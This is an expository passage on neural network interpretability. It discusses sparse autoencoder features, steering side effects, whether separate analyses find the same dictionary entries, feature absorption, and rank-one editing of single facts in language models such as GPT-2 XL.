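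These experiments show that a direction can cause behaviour that matches what it detects. This is evidence for functional discreteness but not proof, because functional discreteness also requires other representations to stay unchanged, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* did not measure. Large changes to a feature make side effects likely. Suppose another feature has a cosine of 0.1 with the Golden Gate Bridge feature and the same maximum strength, and later layers read it with a dot product. Setting the bridge feature to ten times its maximum then adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 times that maximum to the other feature's read-out, as much as it ever reaches naturally. At a cosine of 0.3, it adds three times the maximum. The model's new behaviour could therefore come partly from other San Francisco features with similar directions.

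The researchers usually had to set features outside their normal range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because related features are normally active together, and they were changing only one. When they set a feature to about 100 times its maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

Removing a feature where it is naturally active is a gentler test. The researchers gave the model the sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and set active features to zero one at a time. The features that contributed most to the model predicting "Sacramento" rather than "Albany" were those for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the researchers changed the sentence to be about the team's biggest rival, the features for Bryant and the Lakers still had the largest effects,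 but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect.

This test comes closer to the Clouseau question than anything in Network A, because it indicates which of several stored contents contributed to an answer. The researchers admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked and that other prompts gave less clear results. The test also separates concepts rather than propositions, since a feature for California is not a belief that Los Angeles is in California.

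The same experiment showed that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its influence. The California feature was only the 97th most active across the sentence about the capital. Across this sentence and one about emotions, the correlation between a feature's activity and the effect of removing it was just 0.12. As in the motion-and-colour networks, being able to read a feature from the network's activity doesn't show that the network uses it.

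### Measuring the side effects

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) measured how steering one feature affects others. Duan tested 300 features in each of four models (GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B). In each test, Duan added one feature's decoder direction to the activity at the last token of a text, then recorded the changes in the model's scores for possible next tokens and in a set of frequently active features in a later layer.

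Duan calculated two numbers for each feature, stability and spread. Stability is the absolute value of the cosine between the change in the scores in one text and the average change over all texts, averaged over the texts. It is 1 if steering always changes the scores along the same line. Spread is the number of later features that changed by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the scores.

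If interference causes side effects, features with close neighbours should disturb more other features. In GPT-2-small, the best single predictor of how many later features a feature disturbed was the average cosine between its direction and those of its nearest neighbours, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best predictor was how strongly the feature's direction acts directly on the output scores, with a correlation of 0.46. Overlap therefore matters, but it is not the main factor in every model.

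Duan also used several such measurements to predict which features would steer cleanly, and tested the predictions on new texts.

| Model | Stability: predicted clean | Stability: predicted messy | Spread: predicted clean | Spread: predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.61 | 0.54 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
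| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The differences were statistically significant on both measures in GPT-2-small, on stability alone in Pythia-70M, and on spread alone in the two larger models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer later features for the same effect on the output. Every group had side effects. Stability was about 0.2 in the two larger models, meaning that the effect of steering also depended heavily on the text.

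These figures are a first measurement and have clear weaknesses. Duan added the same multiple of each direction in every model, but that amount may be large in one model and small in another, so comparisons between models are unreliable. The spread measure also counts every change in a later feature as a side effect. For example, strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge feature probably should change a San Francisco feature, but the measure counts that change the same way as accidental interference.

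Steering can also weaken a model's other abilities. Duan cites O'Brien and colleagues (2024), who improved a model's safety behaviour by steering with a sparse autoencoder but made it worse at unrelated tasks. But Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) report in *AxBench* that Karvonen and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for a narrower task, stopping models from writing regular expressions (search patterns) in code, and that no competing method gave a better balance between control and preserved abilities.

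### Comparison with simpler methods

Wu and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with other ways of detecting a concept and of steering a model to write about it. They used two sizes of Gemma 2, Google's open model, and 500 concepts for each layer they tested. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one is low. For detection, a score of 1 means a method always ranks texts with the concept above those without it, and 0.5 is chance.

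| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder, published labels | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Prompting means asking the model to include the concept. LoRA trains a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means takes the average activity on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it.

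The last two rows are the most informative. The concepts came from automatically written labels for sparse autoencoder features, and these labels are often poor. When Wu and colleagues instead chose the feature that best matched their example texts, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Bad labels therefore explain much of the weak detection, but a direction that is good for detecting a concept may still be poor for producing it. Stronger interventions made the model worse at following instructions with every steering method, not just sparse autoencoders.

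In an informal comparison, Anthropic's researchers had found steering with a feature more effective than steering with a difference in means. Only feature steering worked in five of seven cases, and both methods worked about equally well in the other two. But the researchers had selected cases where feature steering already worked, and they calculated each difference from only a few examples, whereas Wu and colleagues had 72 examples with each concept and 72 without. A sparse autoencoder may still be the better choice when examples are scarce or when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for.

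Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. They matched features in Gemma 2 to users' tags for posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They discarded features with little direct effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each. These features steered nearly as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. The result shows that some features are effective, but it doesn't show that a typical feature is, because the method keeps only the best matches.

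None of these scores measures functional discreteness directly. A steering score may be low because the autoencoder found the wrong direction for a concept that the model does represent separately. Even when the score is high, steering may affect concepts that the judge did not rate.

### What the list leaves out and what it imposes

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained. Because variance is a squared quantity, the typical error could be up to about 59 percent (the square root of 0.35) of the typical variation in the activity. Duan cites Engels and colleagues (2024), who called this remainder the "dark matter" of sparse autoencoders and found that much of it is predictable from the original activity, so it is not just random noise. It may contain features that the dictionary lacks, or parts of those it has. That possibility weakens the evidence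 from removing features, because the researchers always added the error back. If removing a feature has little effect, the model may not use that content, or enough of the content may remain in the error for the model to use.

Training rewards a sparse autoencoder for explaining activations with short lists of features, so it will produce such lists whether or not the model uses them. Prieto and colleagues' network for American cities, for example, represented each city as a position on a two-dimensional map. A large dictionary trained on that map could give every compass direction its own entry. Each city would then need only one entry, with a strength equal to its distance from the centre, and the sparsity penalty would be as low as possible for an exact reconstruction. The map's two continuous features would look like many discrete ones.

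*Scaling Monosemanticity* acknowledges that there is no known correct answer to check a dictionary against. The researchers used the loss, which measures accuracy and sparsity, only as a stand-in for interpretability. Causal tests help, since an arbitrary list would be unlikely to contain directions with such recognizable effects. But they support only the features that researchers have tested, and nobody has tested most of the millions of entries.

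Researchers now treat the 2024 study as an early demonstration that the method works on large models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists dead and duplicated features among the method's known failures. It also discusses newer tools, including transcoders and crosscoders. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input using a sparse list of features, so the features describe a step in the computation instead of a single state. A crosscoder is used to find features that span several layers, which a dictionary for one layer can capture only in part.

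## Whether two analyses of the same model find the same features

If Anthropic's researchers retrained a dictionary on the same activity from Claude 3 Sonnet and got different entries, at least some of those entries would reflect the analysis rather than the model. It therefore helps to use "feature" only for what the model represents and "entry" for an item in an autoencoder's dictionary.

Finding both a dictionary's directions and which of its entries are active requires much stronger conditions than finding the active entries when the dictionary is already known.

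### When the dictionary is known

A code lists the active entries and their strengths. Whether it is unique depends on the dictionary's coherence μ, which *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) defines as the largest cosine between any two directions, ignoring sign. According to a theorem set out in *An Improved Lower Bound of The Spark With Application* (2012), a code is the sparsest possible if its number of active entries is below

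(1 + 1/μ)/2

and no other code with as few entries produces the same activity. At a coherence of 0.1 the limit is 5.5, so codes with up to five active entries are unique.

To see why, suppose that two different codes, each with five active entries, produced the same activity. Subtracting one from the other would leave a weighted sum of at most ten directions that equals zero. We can rescale the weights so that the largest is 1 and take the dot product of the sum with the direction that has this weight. That direction contributes 1, because all directions have length 1. The other nine contribute at most 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, which is too little to cancel it, so the two codes cannot be different.

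The three directions in a plane from the opening section have a coherence of 0.5, which guarantees unique codes only when a single entry is active. That example showed that uniqueness fails with two active entries.

The guarantee is weak for real dictionaries because related entries have similar directions. If even one pair has a cosine of 0.7, the guarantee covers only codes with one active entry. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, an average token activated up to about 300 entries. Guaranteeing unique codes of that size would require a coherence below about 0.0017, which takes roughly 360,000 dimensions when features far outnumber dimensions.

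Codes can be unique even when the theorem does not guarantee it. In 100 dimensions, if every set of 100 directions is linearly independent, codes with up to 50 active entries are unique regardless of coherence. But some of those sets may be almost dependent, and then a little noise can make two codes indistinguishable. A unique code may also be hard to find. Donoho and Elad (2003) note in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* that finding the sparsest code generally requires a combinatorial search. A sparse autoencoder calculates every strength in one step, so it can miss a unique code.

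### When the dictionary has to be learned

An analyst who chooses the directions in a dictionary can make any single activity vector look simple by adding an entry in the same direction. The data can therefore determine a dictionary only if the number of entries is limited and there are many more activity vectors than entries. Even then, the order and scale of the entries remain arbitrary.

The features must also occur in varied combinations. Suppose features 1 and 2 always occur together, with strengths that vary independently. The activity then fills part of a plane, and many pairs of directions in that plane describe it equally well. If feature 1 sometimes occurs with feature 3 instead, those cases lie in a second plane. The two planes meet in a line, which gives the direction of feature 1.

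Hillar and Sommer (2011) turned this idea into a theorem in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* The theorem assumes that the true dictionary has n entries, each activity vector combines at most k of them, and no two different combinations of that size produce the same activity. It also assumes that the data include k + 1 activity vectors with random strengths for every possible set of k entries. Then, with probability one, any dictionary of n entries that reproduces all these vectors exactly, using at most k entries for each, is the original apart from order and scale.

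With ten features and two active at a time, there are 45 pairs, so 135 activity vectors are enough. With a million features, there are about 500 billion pairs, and the theorem requires 1.5 trillion vectors. For larger k, the number of vectors quickly becomes too large to collect. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) relaxed these conditions in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals*. They showed that some or all of the original directions can be recovered from noisy data even if the analyst overestimates the number of entries or far fewer combinations occur.

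Hillar and Sommer's theorem applies to any method that reproduces the data with sufficiently sparse codes. Sparse autoencoders reproduce the data only approximately, and those for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained. Nobody knows the true number of features either. A unique answer is therefore possible in theory, but experiments are needed to determine whether sparse autoencoders find it.

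### The same data with a different random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 entries and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

The order of the entries is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first paired the entries of the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

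By this rule, the two dictionaries shared 42 percent of their entries. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries, the figure was 30 percent. The cosines formed two groups, one high and one low, so a slightly different threshold would not change the result much. The share also barely changed when several entries could have the same partner, so the one-to-one pairing does not explain the result.

Some of the unshared entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its partner, with a cosine of only 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. By contrast, an entry for adverbs of frequency, such as "often", had a partner with a cosine of 0.97 and almost the same description.

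Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia layer, each with a different random seed. On average, about 35 percent of the entries in one dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. This percentage fell slowly as they added autoencoders, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. If the curve is right, a new autoencoder would still learn some features missing from all the earlier ones, however many had been trained.

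Content can still be separately readable when only one dictionary has an entry for it. For example, a second dictionary may have no entry for country names in Supreme Court citations, but a probe trained on examples of such citations might detect them in the same activity. Training with different seeds shows that sparse autoencoders do not reliably find the same directions, but it does not show that the model confuses the contents.

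### Whether entries are basic units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different sizes. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Most of their dictionaries came from one layer of GPT-2 Small and had between 768 and 98,304 entries.

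One test of completeness added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the entry carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which was now counted twice. The 1,536-entry dictionary had an entry for the phrase "make sure", while the closest entries in the 768-entry dictionary had cosines of only about 0.3 with it. On texts where this entry was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, twice the larger dictionary's increase. Of the 1,536 entries, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

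Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their entries may be less atomic. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have an entry for each of the six properties, as in Thorpe's compositional code, while a larger one can have an entry for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", as in Thorpe's local code.

The sparsity penalty is lower with the nine entries for combinations such as "blue square" than with separate entries for colours and shapes. Suppose "blue" and "square" have orthogonal directions and both have strength 1. Two separate entries incur a penalty of 2λ, where λ is the weight of the penalty. A single entry pointing halfway between them needs a strength of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activity exactly. The larger dictionary would therefore list "blue square" as one item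 even if the model represented colour and shape along independent directions.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It had to rebuild each direction from about four of 2,304 more general ones. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given a list of parts, a language model picked the matching dictionary entry out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

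This is good evidence that the directions have a common structure, but weaker evidence that the model represents Einstein as a compound. The second autoencoder explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and it was designed to produce short lists of parts. The general directions did resemble entries in dictionaries of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activity, so they are not just products of the second autoencoder. But Prieto and colleagues found that networks can give related features overlapping directions because the overlap helps the read-out. Einstein's direction could therefore resemble the one for scientists even if the model represents Einstein as a unit. To settle this, researchers would have to remove one part, such as the component for German things, and test which of the model's answers about Einstein changed.

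### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary sometimes replaces one general entry with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary it became three entries, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting by looking at how models name the first letter of a word, a task with known correct answers. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, they found separate entries for words starting with lowercase "l" and capital "L". The two entries together detected the letter clearly better than either alone. This kind of splitting does little harm, since both entries are easy to find and each detects its own cases accurately.

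Absorption is more misleading. Another dictionary had an entry that seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short", where an entry for that particular word was active instead. The "short" entry's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction a probe had learned for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main entry's cosine. But its activation on "short" was about five times as strong as the main entry's on other words, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

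Chanin and colleagues checked that the model used this component. Removing the "short" entry greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but removing everything in the entry except its "starts with S" component had almost no effect. The model had therefore represented the first letter of "short" as usual, and the gap was in the dictionary.

The blue-square calculation also explains absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have orthogonal directions, each with strength 1 when present. "Short" never occurs without "starts with S", so the only two cases to describe are "starts with S" alone and both together.

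| Case | Separate entries | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" alone | "starts with S" at 1; penalty λ | "starts with S" at 1; penalty λ |
| Both present | "starts with S" at 1 and "short" at 1; penalty 2λ | combined entry at 1.41; penalty 1.41λ |

Both descriptions are exact, and absorption has the lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a setting like this, and showed that it also occurs in training. They trained an autoencoder with four entries on four features with orthogonal directions. The autoencoder recovered all four features perfectly when they were independent, but when one feature occurred only together with another, the entry for the first absorbed the direction of the second.

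This failure can occur without superposition, since the four features had 50 dimensions to themselves. It happens because the data lack the variety that Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires. No activity vector contains "short" without "starts with S", so the data alone cannot rule out the combined entry, and the sparsity penalty then favours it. Many concepts are nested in this way; for example, every Labrador is a dog.

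Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. They consider their measurements conservative because they counted a case only if the main entry was completely inactive and one other entry had by far the largest effect. Absorption is a problem for monitoring a model because an entry with a clear label can be inactive while the feature it is supposed to track is present.

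### Two systems with the same features can look dissimilar

The comparisons so far involve two dictionaries for the same model, so their directions lie in the same space. Two networks, or a network and a brain, have different units, so researchers usually compare how they respond to the same inputs. One common method, representational similarity analysis, computes the dot product between a system's responses to each pair of inputs. This gives a table of similarities for each system, and the score is the correlation between the two tables.

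In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) calculated how superposition affects this score. They assumed that two systems represent the same n independent features in m units each, but along unrelated random directions. The tables then reflect both the features and the overlaps between their directions, and those overlaps differ between the systems. The expected score is about m/(m + n).

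With 1,000 features in 100 units, the score is only about 0.09, even though the two systems represent exactly the same features. The features are also still readable. If ten are active at a time, recovering them takes roughly 10 × ln(1,000/10), or 46, of the 100 units, ignoring a constant factor.

The score can be higher for a pair of systems that shares fewer features. Suppose two other systems have 500 units each and share only half of their 1,000 features. By the same calculation, their score is about 0.17, nearly twice that of the pair with identical features. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in their simulations. A low score between a brain area and a network is therefore weak evidence that they represent different things, unless researchers know how densely each system packs its features.

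Real systems may differ less than random ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that similar networks may arrange their features in similar ways, and that some cells in the visual system, such as those selective for faces, are very similar across individuals.

In simulations by Liu and colleagues, training a sparse autoencoder on each system's activity restored most of the lost similarity. This need not conflict with the results of Paulo and Belrose, because the two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues used linear regression, which predicts one set of numbers from weighted sums of another. Two dictionaries can predict each other well even if few of their entries match one to one. The simulated features were also independent, and the autoencoders had exactly as many entries as there were features.

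Liu and colleagues also compared DINO and CLIP, two families of vision models. In most comparisons, one model's autoencoder entries predicted the other model's activity better than the first model's raw activity did. But they had trained the autoencoders for each pair together, so that one sparse code had to reconstruct the activity of both models. This training favors entries that the models have in common, so the result does not show that separate analyses would agree.

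### Circles and curves

Dictionaries may also disagree because some of what a model represents does not divide into a list of separate items. Leask and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues (2024) found a group of autoencoder entries in GPT-2 whose combined output for the names of weekdays forms a circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels and colleagues also changed the position on such circles in two larger models, and concluded that the models use this position to answer questions like which day comes two days after Monday.

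If the seven days are evenly spaced around the circle, neighbours are about 51 degrees apart and their directions have a cosine of 0.62. Two analysts studying these activations should find the same plane, the same order of days and the same angles between them. They may choose different zero directions, but this difference is as trivial as the order of entries in a dictionary, so the circle is identifiable.

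Two analyses can describe the same circle with different dictionary entries. Suppose that the activity can lie anywhere on a circle, with every position equally common. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart can describe every position, using at most two at a time. If we rotate all three by 60 degrees, they describe the circle just as well, with the same average penalty. Each new direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the nearest old one, so the two dictionaries share no entries by Paulo and Belrose's rule, even though they describe the same circle in the same plane. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different seeds may lead to different ways of dividing up such features.

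Weekdays are an imperfect example of a continuum because there are only seven, and the circle alone does not show that the positions in between mean anything. Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) describes a case with many more values. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes text in fixed-width lines, it must track how many characters the current line already contains. The model represents this count as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Individual dictionary entries respond to overlapping ranges of the count, so the curve can look like many discrete features, as the map of cities could.

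A curve of this kind has no state discreteness, because neighbouring positions blend. It can still be separately readable if a decoder can recover the position while other contents are present. It can also be functionally discrete as a whole. Removing the weekday plane would erase the day and might leave the month intact, but removing Tuesday's direction would also distort Monday and Wednesday.

### Poor training or the wrong unit

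A defender of sparse autoencoders could argue that the dictionaries disagree because their training was inadequate, and some evidence supports this. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, longer training increased the share of common entries. Rarely active entries, which had fewer examples to learn from, tended not to be shared, though there were many exceptions. The design of the autoencoder matters too. Dictionaries trained with the ordinary sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small GPT-2 dictionaries of this kind had found more than 90 percent of entries in common.

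But agreement fell as dictionaries grew, the opposite of what one would expect if larger and better autoencoders were converging on the true features. Better training will not remove absorption, because absorption lowers the loss that training minimizes. Perfectly trained autoencoders might all have a "starts with S" feature that excludes "short", and all be wrong about the model. Agreement can also have a cause unrelated to the model's features. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, had started from the same seed, which may explain why another group had matched entries between neighbouring layers so successfully.

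It is also hard to tell whether an autoencoder is well trained. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result from Korznikov and colleagues, who kept the directions of some autoencoders close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A high score therefore does not show that training has found the model's own directions, and two dictionaries can both score well while containing different entries. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds and identifiability as separate problems, and solving the first would not solve the second.

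The other reply is that individual entries are the wrong thing to compare. The circle supports this, since two dictionaries can have no entries in common and still describe the same plane. Liu and colleagues' simulations support it too, because a comparison that allowed weighted sums found similarity that a comparison of raw activity had missed. The reply also fits the splitting of "L", where two entries in one dictionary cover the same cases as one entry in another. It does not account for the "make sure" entry, because the smaller dictionary reconstructed those texts worse, which means it had lost information rather than just divided it differently.

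It is still unclear which explanation applies to most unshared entries. One could take the entry for country names in Supreme Court citations and measure how much of its direction a few related entries in the other dictionary can reproduce. (The test has to use only a few entries because the thousands in the whole dictionary can reproduce any vector in the space.) If a few were enough, the dictionaries would share a small subspace and divide it differently. If removing that subspace from the model's activity left the model unable to handle such citations but able to answer other questions as before, the subspace would be functionally discrete, regardless of which entries an autoencoder used to describe it.

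## Changing one fact in a language model's shared weights

In everyday psychology, a person can forget where the car keys are and keep the rest of their beliefs. The equivalent for a language model would be a change to its weights that made it answer one question differently and all unrelated questions as before. Some researchers have tried to rewrite single facts in this way. Others have tried to split a model's weights into parts that work separately. This second approach is relevant to whether networks contain a hidden discrete code, which Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded they could not rule out.

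### How a layer recalls a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Each layer of the model contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately.

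To find where the model recalls the fact, the researchers used a method they call causal tracing. They ran the model normally, then again with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" a less likely answer. They then repeated the noisy run but restored the normal activity at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" became likely again, the restored activity carried information needed for the answer.

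Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activity of layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the MLPs' output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention heads' output. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name.

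An MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the incoming activity into a pattern over the MLP's hidden units. Meng and colleagues treat this pattern as a key, k, and the MLP's output as a value, v. The second matrix, W, turns the key into the value, so v = Wk. If the key represents the Eiffel Tower, the value should carry facts about the tower, such as its location in Paris. Every key passes through the same matrix, so the facts share weights, like the memories in a Hopfield network.

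### Rewriting one fact

Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Suppose we want a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. ROME first averages the keys from 50 short texts that end with "Eiffel Tower", which gives the key k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Rome" when v\* replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower. Finally, ROME changes W so that k\* produces v\*:

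Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here C is the sum of the outer products of the layer's keys with themselves, estimated from Wikipedia text. The added matrix is an outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one, like a single memory's contribution in a Hopfield network. It may alter every weight in W, but it has the smallest total squared effect on the outputs for the other keys of all the changes that give k\* its new value.

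On their project page, Meng and colleagues show the result of this edit in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome when given a prompt about travel there from Berlin, and named places in Rome when asked what was near the tower.

The formula also gives the side effect on any other key k. Multiplying the added matrix by k gives

Ŵk − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k)/(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

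The vector v\* − Wk\* is the change in the Eiffel Tower's value, and the fraction is how much of that change is added to the other key's value. If all keys have length 1 and the inputs to W are uncorrelated and equally variable, C cancels out and the fraction is the cosine between the two keys. If another landmark's key has a cosine of 0.1 with the Eiffel Tower's, a tenth of the change is then added to that landmark's value.

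When inputs are correlated, C can remove much of this interference. Suppose a layer stores only the keys (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. C is then a diagonal matrix with entries 18 and 2, so C⁻¹k\* for the first key is (1/6, 1/2). Its dot product with the first key is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and with the second it is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, so editing the first key has no effect on the second. The same correction separated the overlapping features in the opening section, and it has the same limit here. If the edited key is a weighted sum of other keys, the value of at least one of those keys must also change, because W is linear.

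Facts about the same subject overlap completely. A language model processes text from left to right, so its key for "Eiffel Tower" cannot depend on whether the sentence goes on to mention the tower's location or its designer. Editing the location therefore applies the same full change in value when the model is asked about the designer. Only a suitable choice of v\* can protect the other facts about the tower, and the penalty in ROME's search covers only one continuation of the sentence.

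### How separate the edits are

According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a model can collapse when researchers use ROME to edit several facts in succession. A corrected version, r-ROME, prevents the collapse, but the model's scores on general language tests such as GLUE still decline slowly as edits accumulate.

Accumulated interference could explain the slow decline. Suppose the keys of 100 edits each have a cosine of 0.1 or −0.1 with some unedited key, and the edits change values by equal amounts in unrelated directions. Their combined effect on the unedited key's value is typically as large as one full edit, since 0.1 × √100 = 1. Side effects that are harmless one at a time can therefore add up, as they do when a Hopfield network stores too many patterns.

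An edit also may not carry over to the facts it implies. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that an edited model may complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" but not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower". Edits also seem to depend on words more than concepts, since the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. Chalmers cites two investigations from 2022 for these weaknesses. One of them, the post *But is it really in Rome?*, describes tests on GPT-2 and, less often, GPT-J, so newer models may behave differently.

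Meng and colleagues acknowledge that each edit works in only one direction and that changing both directions takes two edits. This is because ROME attaches the new value to the key for the Eiffel Tower, not to the key for Rome. The edited association is more discrete than a human belief in this respect, since a person who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could normally use that belief to answer questions in either direction.

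Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model, to measure specificity. For each statement, they tested rewordings and prompts about similar subjects for which the original answer is correct. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should still place other Paris landmarks in Paris. They compared ROME with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new statement.

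| GPT-2 XL | New answer preferred | New answer preferred after rewording | Correct answer preferred for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |

ROME was the only tested method that generalized to rewordings without badly disturbing similar subjects. But the last column counts only how often the correct answer stays more likely than the new one, so it doesn't show smaller changes. The correct answer's average lead fell from 5.0 to 4.2 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and from 7.3 to 5.2 in GPT-J, but most of the interference was too weak to reverse an answer. The prompts for that column also cover only other subjects, not other facts about the edited subject, which the edit is more likely to affect.

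After an edit, it is not always obvious which other answers should change. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL so that it gave Pierre Curie's field as medicine. The edited model then described him as the inventor of the first vaccine and as a collaborator of the physician Joseph Lister. These details fit the new career, but the edit does not imply them. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will produce plausible new claims that have no basis. In everyday psychology, some related beliefs can change together, so a fair test of functional discreteness has to separate the consequences of the new fact from interference.

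### Whether editing reveals where a fact was stored

Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as evidence that middle-layer MLPs store facts. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name, as expected from causal tracing, and generalized best at layer 18, close to the layer where restoring activity had the largest effect. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that where a fact seems to be stored does not predict where editing works best. Averages over many facts could still peak in similar layers for tracing and editing, even if tracing a particular fact did not help in choosing where to edit it.

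The update formula helps explain why an edit could succeed in a layer that had contributed little to the original answer. It makes W produce v\* from k\* regardless of what W produced before, so the edit can work if later layers use the new output. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. A successful edit therefore shows that the weights can acquire a fairly separate new association, but not that the old fact was a separate item in those weights or that the edit erased it from the rest of the model.

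Anyone who keeps the added matrix can undo an edit exactly by subtracting it, as with a memory in a Hopfield network. But training leaves no such record for the facts a model learns, so finding separate parts in the original weights requires a different method.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition expresses a network's weights as a sum of components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes two versions from the same year. In Braun and colleagues' version, each component can span all the network's weights, and training keeps only the most influential components active on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues then reduced the amount of computation by using rank-one parts and training a function to estimate which parts each input needs.

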